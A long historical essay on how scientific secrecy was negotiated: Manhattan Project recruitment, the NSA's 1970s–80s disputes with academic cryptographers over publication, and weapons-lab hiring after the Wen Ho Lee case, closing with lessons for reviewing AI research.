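Secrecy was already the policy when General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, in September 1942. Groves (1963) told an interviewer that the country's scientists had established it first. He extended it to cover every other nation, including Russia, reasoning that the American government was paying for the work and the results were not his to give away. By then secrecy protected a national asset as well as keeping dangerous knowledge from Germany.

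Groves wanted the scientists at the new bomb laboratory to serve as army officers, and Oppenheimer agreed. This nearly wrecked recruitment, according to the historian Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. Many nuclear physicists already worked on radar at the civilian Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 30 January 1943 Oppenheimer met several physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, including three from the radar laboratory: Robert Bacher, on leave from Cornell; Isidor Rabi, its deputy director; and Luis Alvarez, on loan from the University of California. Bacher asked who would have final authority. He recalled that "we were horrified" when Oppenheimer admitted that the bomb laboratory would be military.

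Rabi set out four conditions, which Oppenheimer passed on to James Conant, who supervised the project's science:

1. The laboratory must be civilian. Rabi's group expected a staff of soldiers and civilians to quarrel, and feared that military orders would end the laboratory's scientific autonomy.
2. The Army could carry out security measures, but the laboratory must decide which measures to apply.
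3. The laboratory must be able to buy equipment through the civilian research agency as well as through the Army.
4. It must have high priority for the few people it urgently needed.

None of the four conditions was about publishing. Rabi's group assumed the work would be kept secret from outsiders and bargained over who would control it, which fits Stern's finding that scientists' taste for control over their research is better established than their taste for publishing as such. Physicists also had unusual bargaining power. Oppenheimer warned Conant that they would act together if the Army refused the conditions, with the MIT physicists staying away and others who had already agreed to come reconsidering.

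*Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (25 February 1943) offered a compromise. The laboratory would be strictly civilian during its first period, while it carried out experimental studies. In the second period, when dangerous large-scale experiments began, the scientific staff would be commissioned officers, but not before 1 January 1944. No civilian would have to accept a commission. Oppenheimer, rather than the post's commanding officer, would be responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff. He could show the letter to people he was trying to recruit, so they could read the Army's promises before committing.

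Oppenheimer offered Bacher the direction of experimental physics, a seat on the laboratory's governing board, and freedom to run his own division. Bacher accepted, but he wanted more than a promise that the laboratory would stay under civilian control, so his acceptance letter also included his resignation, effective the day the Army took over. The Army never did, and Bacher stayed until the end of the war. Groves seems never to have raised the idea of a takeover again. The resignation may have helped, though it is just as likely that Groves saw no point in disrupting a laboratory that was working.

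Rabi stayed with radar. Oppenheimer wrote to him that he would feel differently if he shared Rabi's belief that the bomb was "the culmination of three centuries of physics", but he saw it mainly as a weapon needed in wartime. He acknowledged that Rabi had good personal reasons for staying away and asked only that he attend a conference and persuade Bacher and Hans Bethe, a leading theorist from Cornell, to come. Both came. Rabi advised the laboratory as a consultant, so he could give it some help without having to accept its terms full-time.

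### The colloquium and Condon's resignation

Groves relied on compartmentalization. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* explains that scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew only about their own part of the project, and workers in the uranium and plutonium plants did not know what they were making. Groves wanted the same rule inside Los Alamos. OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*, a US Energy Department history, says Oppenheimer had suggested from the outset that the secret laboratory be isolated so that its scientists could exchange ideas freely and safely.

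In May 1943, at Bethe's suggestion, the governing board started a weekly colloquium with Teller in charge. Any scientist with a bachelor's degree could attend. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer answered that people keep secrets better when they understand why secrecy matters. Groves allowed the colloquium for the sake of morale, but he forbade discussion of other laboratories' work and of production schedules. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes a memo of 21 June 1943 in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the full exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's rule.

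Bethe later credited the laboratory's success partly to this openness, because a problem raised at a meeting would often interest someone in a quite different branch, who then found an unexpected solution. He was speaking at Oppenheimer's memorial service, where he was unlikely to be critical, but he described a benefit to the work as well as to morale. The colloquium survived the war and the laboratory's move to permanent peacetime secrecy.

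Staff accepted considerable restrictions in return. *Living at Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, describes censors reading outgoing mail and a ban on travelling more than 100 miles away. Staff also had to report chance meetings with outside friends. To raise morale and stress the need for secrecy, the governing board asked for a letter from President Roosevelt. Oppenheimer read it out at the colloquium, so staff knew the president had noticed them even though public recognition would have to wait.

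The colloquium came too late for Edward Condon, a theoretical physicist who had run research at the manufacturer Westinghouse. Oppenheimer had chosen him as his deputy, but Condon resigned on 26 April 1943, after about six weeks. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He believed the rules would prevent Los Alamos from coordinating with the laboratories it depended on. According to the encyclopedia article *Edward Condon*, Groves had objected when Oppenheimer discussed the work with Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves. He wrote in his resignation letter that the security measures would leave him depressed and ineffective, and that he would be more useful at Westinghouse.

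Secrecy was not Condon's only grievance, since he also quarreled with Groves over living conditions (Wang 2001, *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*). He did not reject secret work in general, and he went on advising the project part-time at Berkeley on separating uranium. The colloquium would not have met his main objection even if he had stayed for it, because Groves kept the barriers between laboratories that Condon had complained about. In 1946, when Condon was president of the American Physical Society, Tate asked him whether to print the withheld papers. Condon agreed that more delay would only harm research, but he advised Tate to check first because of what he called "spy scare hysteria".

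### Why physicists came, and how many did

Los Alamos attracted a remarkable staff, but by Seidel's count only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer first set out to recruit came. Few of the refusals on record had to do with secrecy. John Van Vleck stayed at Harvard. Oppenheimer believed Franz Kurie was very keen to join, but Lawrence would not release him from Berkeley. Felix Bloch came and then left for radar work. Robert Wilson's team at Princeton joined as a group, partly because it had just lost its own project.

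The war explains much of why physicists joined Los Alamos, but not why they would choose it over radar work, which also served the fight against Germany. Breit left fission research to work on proximity fuses, which set off a shell near its target, because he expected the bomb to come too late for the war in Europe. The war's main effect on recruitment was to remove the option of open research. Oppenheimer told Pauli that nobody in their field was publishing, because none of them was doing work that could be published. A physicist who turned down Los Alamos would usually have gone to another secret laboratory, and might also have given up a draft deferment.

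This may be why Oppenheimer did not need to pay for silence. Senior academics received twelve-tenths of their university salary, which usually covered ten months, so their monthly pay stayed the same. Oppenheimer found that his own salary exceeded that formula by more than $200 a month and asked the University of California, which ran the laboratory, to reduce it.

Recruits had no fixed end date to make the decision easier. The date in the Groves–Conant letter applied to the civilian phase, and Oppenheimer later recalled that "disappearing into the desert for an indeterminate period" had disturbed many scientists. But everyone expected the war to end, and many recruits were only on leave from university posts, which made an open-ended commitment easier to accept.

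Their future colleagues probably mattered more to recruits. Oppenheimer expected many physicists to follow once a few leading ones had joined, so he worked hard to recruit Bethe and Bacher. Recruits could also judge the case for secrecy themselves. Scientists, unlike technicians and administrative staff, could learn what the laboratory was for, and anyone who had read the journals of 1939 knew why a fission bomb was dangerous.

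Breit took a less flattering view in 1975. He thought many of the project's scientists had wanted to continue their own line of research and further their post-war careers, and he recalled young physicists in Chicago trying hard to impress when they presented their work. Breit was looking back more than thirty years and had himself chosen other work, but his account need not contradict the patriotism that Oppenheimer remembered.

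Secret work could help a career because the people who would be hiring after the war were in the same laboratory. In November 1943 Oppenheimer urged the physics department at Berkeley to appoint Richard Feynman. He called Feynman the most brilliant young physicist at Los Alamos and said Bethe would rather lose any two other men than lose Feynman. The chairman replied that he could make no permanent appointments while so many tenured professors were away, and by then Feynman already had an offer from elsewhere.

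## Academic cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, a subject the US government had until then kept almost entirely to itself. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wanted to slow them down. Unlike General Groves, the agency did not employ the researchers and had no war to appeal to. After threats, secrecy orders and a dispute over grants, the two sides ended up with a system similar to Breit's wartime committee, in which researchers voluntarily sent their papers to the NSA for comment. It lasted about ten years.

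### What the NSA feared and what business wanted

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1976 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way to avoid this, now called public-key cryptography. British government mathematicians had found it a few years earlier and kept it secret. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a working system, known as RSA after their initials.

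Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, a January 1988 article for mathematicians, explains how RSA works. The recipient picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n and another number, a. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power a, divides by n and sends the remainder. To decode the message, the recipient raises that remainder to the power x, divides by n and keeps the new remainder. The number x is chosen so that a × x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1) × (q − 1).

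If p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33. If a is 3, x can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. Cubing the message 4 gives 64, and the remainder after dividing by 33 is the encoded message, 31. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone can encode with 33 and 3, but an eavesdropper needs p and q to work out x. Finding p and q is easy for 33 but was, as far as anyone then knew, hopeless for a number of a hundred digits.

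A country that learned in 1939 that uranium could power a bomb still needed years of engineering and enormous factories to build one, but a programmer who read the RSA paper could implement the cipher. Once the idea was public, the NSA therefore had much less opportunity than Groves had had to keep the details secret.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a paper for a National Academies panel, describes the government's worries. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or learn from the open literature that their existing codes were weak and replace them. Published work might also help them attack American codes, which stay in use for decades. Some American encoding equipment in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last through 2030.

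The case for open research rested on the commercial use of computers. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) quotes an estimate that US banks moved about $400 billion a day by computer. Estimates of annual losses from electronic theft ranged from $100 million to $3 billion, so the true figure was very uncertain. Hellman argued in a 1977 memo that government control of codes had served the Allies well in the war, but that weak commercial encryption had since become a threat to national security.

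Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA director in the summer of 1977, was at first puzzled by the researchers' interest in encryption. He told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who wrote about the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine, that the only buyers of encryption he knew of besides governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the researchers about it and learned that they were trying to protect commercial computers, a problem the NSA had not yet taken up.

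So both sides could claim to be protecting the public. The NSA had no commercial motive, but its own work would become harder if everyone had good ciphers, which gave researchers a reason to doubt its judgement of the danger.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the society's headquarters about its articles and meetings on cryptography. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking several laws, including the arms-export rules in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. A symposium at Cornell University that October was to include papers by Hellman's group. Meyer's letter gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

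The export rules required a State Department licence to send abroad anything on a list of munitions, which included cryptographic devices and technical data about them. By Pierce's account, the State Department treated even spoken disclosure of such data to a foreigner as an export. Officials could therefore apply the rules to an open scientific meeting inside the United States, and according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), they did. A wilful violation carried up to two years in prison.

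Hellman had already tried to avoid trouble by asking NSA staff which topics he should leave alone, but they had refused to tell him. Naming the topics would have revealed where the secrets were, a difficulty the agency faced again in 2026 over findings by AI companies. The refusal also meant that Hellman could not comply even though he was willing to.

Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded three days before the symposium that publishing was legal. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him if the government prosecuted, but that if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Schwartz advised against letting the students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own work. They weren't university employees, so Stanford might struggle to justify paying for their defence, and a long court case would hurt a student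 more than a tenured professor.

Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway. After talking to their families, they stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers. As with Herbert Anderson's thesis in 1940, the restriction was hardest on researchers who had not yet established reputations.

The government took no action. Inman denied that the NSA was behind the letter, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The letter drew press coverage to the research it was meant to discourage. The work was spreading quickly anyway. After *Scientific American* described RSA that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

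In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The opinion was not binding, and Pierce notes that the NSA still claimed the rules gave it authority over publications. Researchers knew that the law probably protected them, but no court had ruled on the question.

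### Two secrecy orders

The NSA had stronger legal authority over patent applications, because the Invention Secrecy Act let a defence agency demand secrecy from any applicant. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order, issued at the NSA's request. If he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office gave no reason and did not tell him how long the order would last or whether he could appeal.

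Davida protested publicly, and the university's chancellor complained to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the research. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June 1978. Landau reports that officials called it a "bureaucratic snafu". In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, Bremer (1978) explained on behalf of the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation that it had not used the official remedies and that the university administration's contacts had apparently got the order lifted, so an inventor without such support might have waited longer.

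The other secrecy order of that spring was deliberate. Engineers in Seattle, among them Carl Nicolai, had applied to patent a cheap voice scrambler. A reader's comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes the NSA's declassified history of the decision. The research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting American communications saw no need for secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, who headed the latter, pointed out that the design used well-known, open techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate disagreed, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted the order in October.

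The reviewers were probably as well qualified as any group could be, yet they disagreed about a scrambler built from published parts. Inman's tie-breaking rule also hurt the agency in a way he may not have considered. Like Meyer's letter, the two orders made cryptographers suspicious just as he was hoping to win their cooperation.

### The grants to Adleman and Rivest

The NSA could also influence what researchers worked on. In 1977 two of its officials visited the NSF, which funded much of the university work, and the NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. The NSF would not accept objections without reasons, and it kept the final decision. The NSA could easily miss things in such reviews. It had approved an earlier proposal from Rivest, who later used the money to help develop RSA. According to the NSA's internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, Rivest's wording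 "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that the two researchers seek NSA funding instead. Adleman protested, fearing that the NSA would classify his work.

The NSF gave him the grant in December, but he had to tell the foundation immediately about any results that might need classifying. He also had to let it review them before publication and wait up to 60 days for a decision. If the government classified the results, he had to help it secure all related notes and papers.

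MIT, where Rivest worked, refused this wording because it conflicted with the university's policy on cryptographic research. MIT also considered it unnecessary, because the university already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated a clause that both accepted, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, about a year after Inman's letter. Wallerstein does not give the new text, but MIT's response shows that it objected to waiting for permission, not to the NSA reading its results.

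Individual researchers could do less. Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant because he feared the NSA would control his research. The NSA made the first award from its own programme of unclassified grants in the 1982 budget year, and researchers who distrusted the agency could choose not to apply.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act that would have let the government restrict cryptographic research directly. According to the NSA's history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was wary of anything that affected academic freedom. He then asked for talks. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included university administrators, the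 NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies.

The group considered making prepublication review compulsory and rejected it. None of the outside members had security clearance or asked for it, so they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily if they had a choice. In 1981 they proposed a trial of the following system:

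- The NSA would consult the technical societies on which research areas to cover, and invite authors in those areas to send in their papers.
- Authors would submit to the NSA and to a journal at the same time, so that security review added little or no delay.
- The NSA would return papers promptly and explain any change, deletion or delay it wanted, "to the extent feasible".
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser.
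- Neither authors nor publishers had to take part, and those who did were free to ignore the NSA's advice.

Only Davida voted against it. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. Above all, he thought the private sector's exposure to electronic spying was a bigger danger than anything published in the journals. This last objection has held up best, and Inman later came to a similar view.

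The researchers were free to refuse, but they faced pressure to agree. Inman had told academics that without an agreement the NSA might go back to Congress. The threat was weaker than it sounded because he had just failed there, but the political mood could have changed.

### Did researchers take part?

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and judged two of them sensitive. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved in those two cases was satisfied with the outcome. Landau reports 35 papers by that year, also with two requests for changes, and more than 500 by the start of 1988. By then the NSA would no longer give exact figures and told her only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher withheld work entirely at the agency's request.

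Pierce called the system a failure in 1984. He quoted a 1982 history of the NSA by the journalist James Bamford, who found that the scheme had been "all but officially ignored". That is hard to reconcile with 500 submissions. Cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year in 1982, so 46 in the first year or so was a large share of the field, and the later total averages around 75 a year. Bamford was probably writing too early to see this. The field was growing quickly, so the share of the literature that the NSA saw later is unknown.

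The low rate of objections, two in 46 papers, is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only papers that people were willing to show the NSA. Authors who expected trouble had the most reason not to submit, while institutions such as MIT routinely sent in everything.

NSA officials, for their part, disliked the precedent of a review that authors could ignore. They also thought it risky to run the review in parallel with the journal's, because referees would already have copies by the time the agency objected. Hellman made the same point from the other side, saying that researchers barred from publishing would "give 100 talks" first. Officials worried most about a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough that might slip through and do serious damage, and they expected the chance of one to grow as business interest drew more people into the field. Years of handling ordinary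 papers well would give little assurance that the system could stop a blockbuster, because a researcher with a breakthrough has the strongest reason to publish and the best prospects of fame.

### A secrecy order that the NSA helped undo

In 1986 Shamir, by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, and his colleagues Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat devised an identification scheme that let a cardholder prove he knew a secret number without revealing anything about it. A dishonest shopkeeper therefore could not learn how to impersonate him. The three applied for a US patent in July and lectured about the scheme that summer in Israel, Europe and the United States.

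The three Israelis' patent application mentioned potential military uses, so the Patent Office had to send it to all the defence agencies. On 6 January 1987, three days before its deadline, the office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The three had done the work in Israel with Israeli money, but the order required them to warn every American they had told that disclosure could mean prison, and to give the US government the names of every foreigner who knew.

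Shamir wrote to the organisers of a New York computing conference to which he had sent the paper, told them they were legally obliged to destroy their copies, and asked for advice. Word spread among computer scientists. Several telephoned the NSA, as did a *New York Times* reporter, and the government withdrew the order within two days. Officials explained that the Army's evaluators had not known that the inventors were foreigners or that the work was already public. Shamir got official word only six weeks later. He gave his talk in May to about 300 people and thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes, but the NSA would not comment.

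Landau's explanation of why the agency might have intervened seems right. By 1987 it had a comfortable relationship with academic cryptographers, and it is much easier to follow the competition "if they send you their papers". The NSA was now getting information through the voluntary system and risked losing it if an order made researchers angry. It had no such relationship to protect when it issued its own orders in 1978.

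In 1989 Merkle, who had stood silently on stage at Cornell, was working at Xerox and had written a paper on ciphers designed to run quickly in software. Xerox sent it to the NSA for review, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a great deal of government business, agreed, as a university would not have done. But a reader of the manuscript had already given a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it to an internet discussion group, apparently against Merkle's wishes. That one posting was enough to defeat the restriction, and Merkle published the work at a conference the next year.

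### How the arrangement ended

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used the review for about a decade before it "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography had grown so quickly. Nobody abolished the review, but as businesses and computer networks adopted encryption, many more people worked in the field, and fewer of them had ties to the professional societies that had negotiated the deal.

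The agency had meanwhile turned to Defense Department research funding and the national encryption standards that companies followed, where it had more control. In the 1970s it had pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and other civilian users, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which gives an attacker 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 would. In 1979 Inman publicly called allegations of NSA tampering "totally false", but declassified documents show that this was misleading at best. Researchers who suspected the NSA of weakening the standard had less reason to trust its judgement of their papers.

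Foreign governments and companies adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than Inman had expected, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than the NSA had predicted. It is unclear whether the review contributed to this, since Inman attributed the slow uptake to a lack of demand and the basic methods had been public since 1977. Asked decades later what he would do differently, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs he would have wanted to know how quickly the academics could supply ciphers to protect private as well as government information.

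Hellman turned out to be largely right, but he was uneasy about how he had made his decision. He recalled deciding to go ahead in the heat of the dispute partly because he would never have "more of an impact on society". After watching a documentary about the Manhattan Project scientists who kept working once Germany was beaten, he concluded that he had chosen what he wanted to do and found the reasons afterwards. He still thought he would have done most of the same things. A researcher's own judgement that publication is safe deserves some of the suspicion that Bostrom recommended for officials who want secrecy.

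### Where the research grew

In 1982 the field still consisted of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, but it was already international. IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings* lists 36 scheduled talks and an informal session at a conference in Santa Barbara. The speakers came from seven countries, including Israel, Sweden, Britain, Canada, West Germany and Taiwan. Universities took part, as did companies such as Bell Labs, American Express and the cash-register maker NCR. One NSA employee gave a talk, and another sat on a panel with Diffie about how to divide responsibility between national and commercial security.

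The commercial market was small but growing. US exports of cryptographic devices, mostly for speech privacy, rose from $800,000 in 1978 to $1.8 million in 1979. An article in NSA's internal magazine, *Cryptolog 126* (March 1994), cited the "ever-increasing mathematical sophistication" of cryptographers outside the agency.

If any work moved abroad, export controls are the most likely reason, and some people in government saw the risk early. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a 1981 study for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood advised keeping restraints on exports and patents to a minimum. But the growth of research in other countries is poor evidence that the rules drove it there. Shamir did his later work in Israel because he was an Israeli at an Israeli institute, and the British and Swedish speakers at Santa Barbara had universities and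 firms at home to work for.

The effect is easier to see in software, where a rule against export applied to the finished product. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Canada since the mid-1990s, had people outside the United States write its encryption code so that they could distribute it everywhere. American mathematicians could still publish theorems at home, but some of the programming that applied them moved to countries with looser rules. The US government substantially relaxed the export rules in 2000.

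### Which conditions hold in AI

Wallerstein thought voluntary review had been workable in cryptography because the field was tiny, the NSA was a technically competent reviewer that used cryptography itself, and papers that would harm the agency's work were rare. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences shared these features.

AI research is far too big to meet the condition on size. Miserocchi and colleagues tracked about 18,000 people making their first submission to a single AI conference, and that many strangers cannot enforce a norm the way a few dozen cryptographers who knew one another could. If the worry is only the training of the most capable models, far fewer people know the hazardous details, perhaps a few thousand at a handful of companies, but they are employees, and their companies compete with one another.

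Most people competent to review AI research work for the labs. A lab that reviewed a rival's paper would learn its methods, and one that reviews its own staff's papers has a commercial interest in delaying them. The NSA had an interest in reading other people's messages, but it was not competing with Rivest to sell ciphers. METR is closer to an outside reviewer, though only within limits that the labs set. The NSA is still an obvious reviewer for the narrow class of AI findings that weaken codes in use.

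The share of AI papers that pose a problem depends on the harm in question. Few describe a break of a working cipher or a recipe for a weapon, so a reviewer could ask for changes to those and approve the rest. But if the harm is speeding up AI development, every good paper on training methods contributes a little, and the best papers contribute the most. A reviewer would have to object often, and to the work researchers most want to publish. The NSA's worry about a blockbuster would apply to much of a frontier lab's best output.

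It also mattered that the cryptographers could say no, a condition missing from Wallerstein's list. The NSA had to keep its objections few and give reasons where it could, or they would have stopped submitting papers. The episode with the Army in 1987 suggests its officials knew this. A researcher at an AI lab who ignores the result of a review risks losing their job, so the lab's reviewers have no comparable reason to hold back unless they fear that people will leave.

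## Secret careers in peacetime: weapons laboratories, the NSA and GCHQ

The physicists who went to Los Alamos in 1943 expected secrecy to end with the war. Since then, governments have needed able scientists to spend whole careers on secret work in peacetime, when open jobs are easy to find. The American nuclear weapons laboratories, the NSA and GCHQ (Britain's equivalent of the NSA) have all managed to hire them. These employers keep secrets mainly for national security, although secrecy about nuclear designs also protects the public. Much of their recruiting relies on mixing secret work with open research.

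### Open research as a way in

After the war Los Alamos remained a weapons laboratory, and in 1952 the government opened a second one at Livermore, California. The University of California ran both until the mid-2000s. A third, Sandia, does much of the engineering.

*Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999) gives the clearest account of how classified and open research can coexist, as they had at Los Alamos for more than fifty years. It was written for the Fellows, a group of the laboratory's most distinguished scientists. With very few exceptions, only US citizens with a security clearance could see classified material. Foreign scientists, 459 of them in technical posts, worked on the open research. Most unclassified results were meant for journals, and the Fellows wrote that publishing them helped staff careers, the laboratory's reputation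 and its recruiting.

Many scientists came to Los Alamos as new PhDs, in temporary postdoctoral posts, to work on subjects like superconductors or turbulence rather than weapons. Some of those who stayed later found weapons problems just as interesting. The Fellows argued that a laboratory in a democracy has to recruit this way because it cannot force good scientists to work on weapons. Professors who decided that Los Alamos was no longer serious about science might also stop sending their best students, including the Americans who could get clearances.

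*Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (Fleck, 2000) reports that Bill Press, the deputy director of Los Alamos, called basic research "the hook" when he spoke to members of Congress in August 2000. Part of the money for this research came from a discretionary fund. Congress had let the laboratories spend 6% of their budgets on research they chose themselves, but cut this to 4% for the 2000 budget year. Press thought the cut was a minor problem compared with the low level of basic research overall, which was 7.4% of the Los Alamos budget.

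Laboratory managers had an interest in saying that recruitment required more research money, but a National Research Council committee that later reviewed the laboratories also thought, according to Lab Manager, that work outside nuclear weapons could make them more attractive to top scientists. Judging by the Fellows' figures, the postdoctoral programme could be selective. Between December 1997 and February 1999 it had 340 applicants, just over half of them foreign, and offered laboratory-funded fellowships to the best 13%. When the laboratory advertised a post in nuclear materials, a subject close to its central mission, none of the 24 applicants was a US citizen.

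### What the Wen Ho Lee case did to applications

In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born weapons scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors charged him in December with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, none of them espionage, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. While he was awaiting trial, two hard drives of nuclear weapons data disappeared at Los Alamos and were later found behind a photocopier. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

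The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, sharply tightened security, announcing polygraph (lie-detector) tests and restricting visits by foreign scientists. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studies weapons scientists, told Morgan (2000, *Secret costs*) that computers at Los Alamos lost their floppy disk drives and staff had to lock their safes every time they went to the bathroom.

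Researchers in the open part of the laboratory could still publish, but within months foreign researchers began to stay away. In February 1999 Los Alamos had chosen five people, all foreign, for its most coveted postdoctoral fellowships. Three declined, including the top two, who told their sponsors they did so because of the situation at the laboratory. The three came from Russia, China and India, which the government classed as sensitive countries.

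*Why science can't be done in isolation*, a 1999 opinion piece by a Los Alamos scientist, puts the fall in top researchers accepting fellowships at 60%. Three out of five is also 60%, so the piece may well describe the same handful of people.

By the end of the year, applications had also fallen. John Browne, the laboratory's director, said in Physics Today's *Los Alamos Director Talks About Security Problems, Morale, and Recruiting Young Scientists* (2000) that applications from Chinese and Indian postdocs had "dropped off precipitously" in recent months, though he added that this might be a statistical fluctuation. That explanation became less likely in February 2000, when no Chinese graduate student, whether from China, Taiwan or the United States, applied for the top fellowships, according to Seton Hall University's extract from a book by the historian Iris Chang. Before the Lee case,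 about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese.

The laboratory's spokesman largely confirmed this, though the laboratory had reason to play it down. He told The Christian Science Monitor in September 2000 (*At labs, tighter security poses security threat*) that the overall number and quality of applicants had held up. But the number of Asians and Asian-Americans accepting the best positions had "virtually dried up", and more people of all backgrounds were refusing offers.

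Two associations of Asian-American academics called for a boycott of the laboratories in March and May 2000, according to Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian*, so the students who stayed away in February were not responding to those calls. The formal boycott probably reinforced a decision that many people had already made on their own or on friends' advice. In 2002 a Los Alamos associate director said the boycott had greatly affected the laboratory's ability to hire Asian-Americans. By then the three laboratories were offering to change their hiring and promotion practices if it ended, according to CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*. The boycott was still in force that June, when *UC professor again urges Asian Americans to abstain from working at Lawrence* (Scharfenberg, 2002) reported that a congressional audit had raised new questions about discrimination at the laboratories.

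Officials disagreed about whether the laboratories had treated Asian staff unfairly. The Energy Department's inspector general found no bias, but he had examined only four security clearance cases, according to Glanz's *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (2001). The department's ombudsman had heard many more complaints but would not break confidentiality by naming the people who made them. Twenty years later Sandia Lab News (2021), the laboratory's own newspaper, acknowledged that annual security briefings from headquarters had included "clear anti-Asian statements" until the department stopped them.

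Who was right may not matter much for recruitment. A Chinese postdoc choosing between Los Alamos and a university could not check whether the laboratory would treat him fairly, and he did not face that risk at the university. The people most put off worked on unclassified subjects, so they were avoiding suspicion rather than secrecy.

### Departures, and the technology boom

Departures are harder to interpret, because the crackdown coincided with the internet boom. HPCwire's *Commercial News* (2000) carries a report by the journalist Katie Hafner with the most detailed figures on people leaving:

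| Group | Share leaving in a year |
|---|---|
| Leading government laboratories, the traditional rate | about 4% |
| Some computing groups at Sandia | 11% |
| Parts of Livermore | 12% |
| Advanced Computing Laboratory at Los Alamos | 41% (14 of 34 people, including some about to leave) |
| Private industry | close to 25% |

Departure rates were highest in computing, where private firms were hiring hardest. A senior scientist earning $90,000 could leave for a salary half as high again, plus stock options. NASA's Ames research centre in Silicon Valley was also losing engineers to start-ups, although it had no weapons secrets and no case like Wen Ho Lee's. Los Alamos would therefore have lost many of its programmers to the boom in any case.

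Pete Beckman, a computer scientist who had worked on software for simulating nuclear tests, blamed both. He told Hafner that he had not minded earning 30% less than in industry, because the work was fun and his colleagues were the smartest people in the world, but that "you can only put up with so much". Four others left with him. Stern's biologists gave up a similar share of their pay for permission to publish. Good colleagues and a sense of serving the country seem to have been worth about as much to Beckman, for as long as he trusted his employer.

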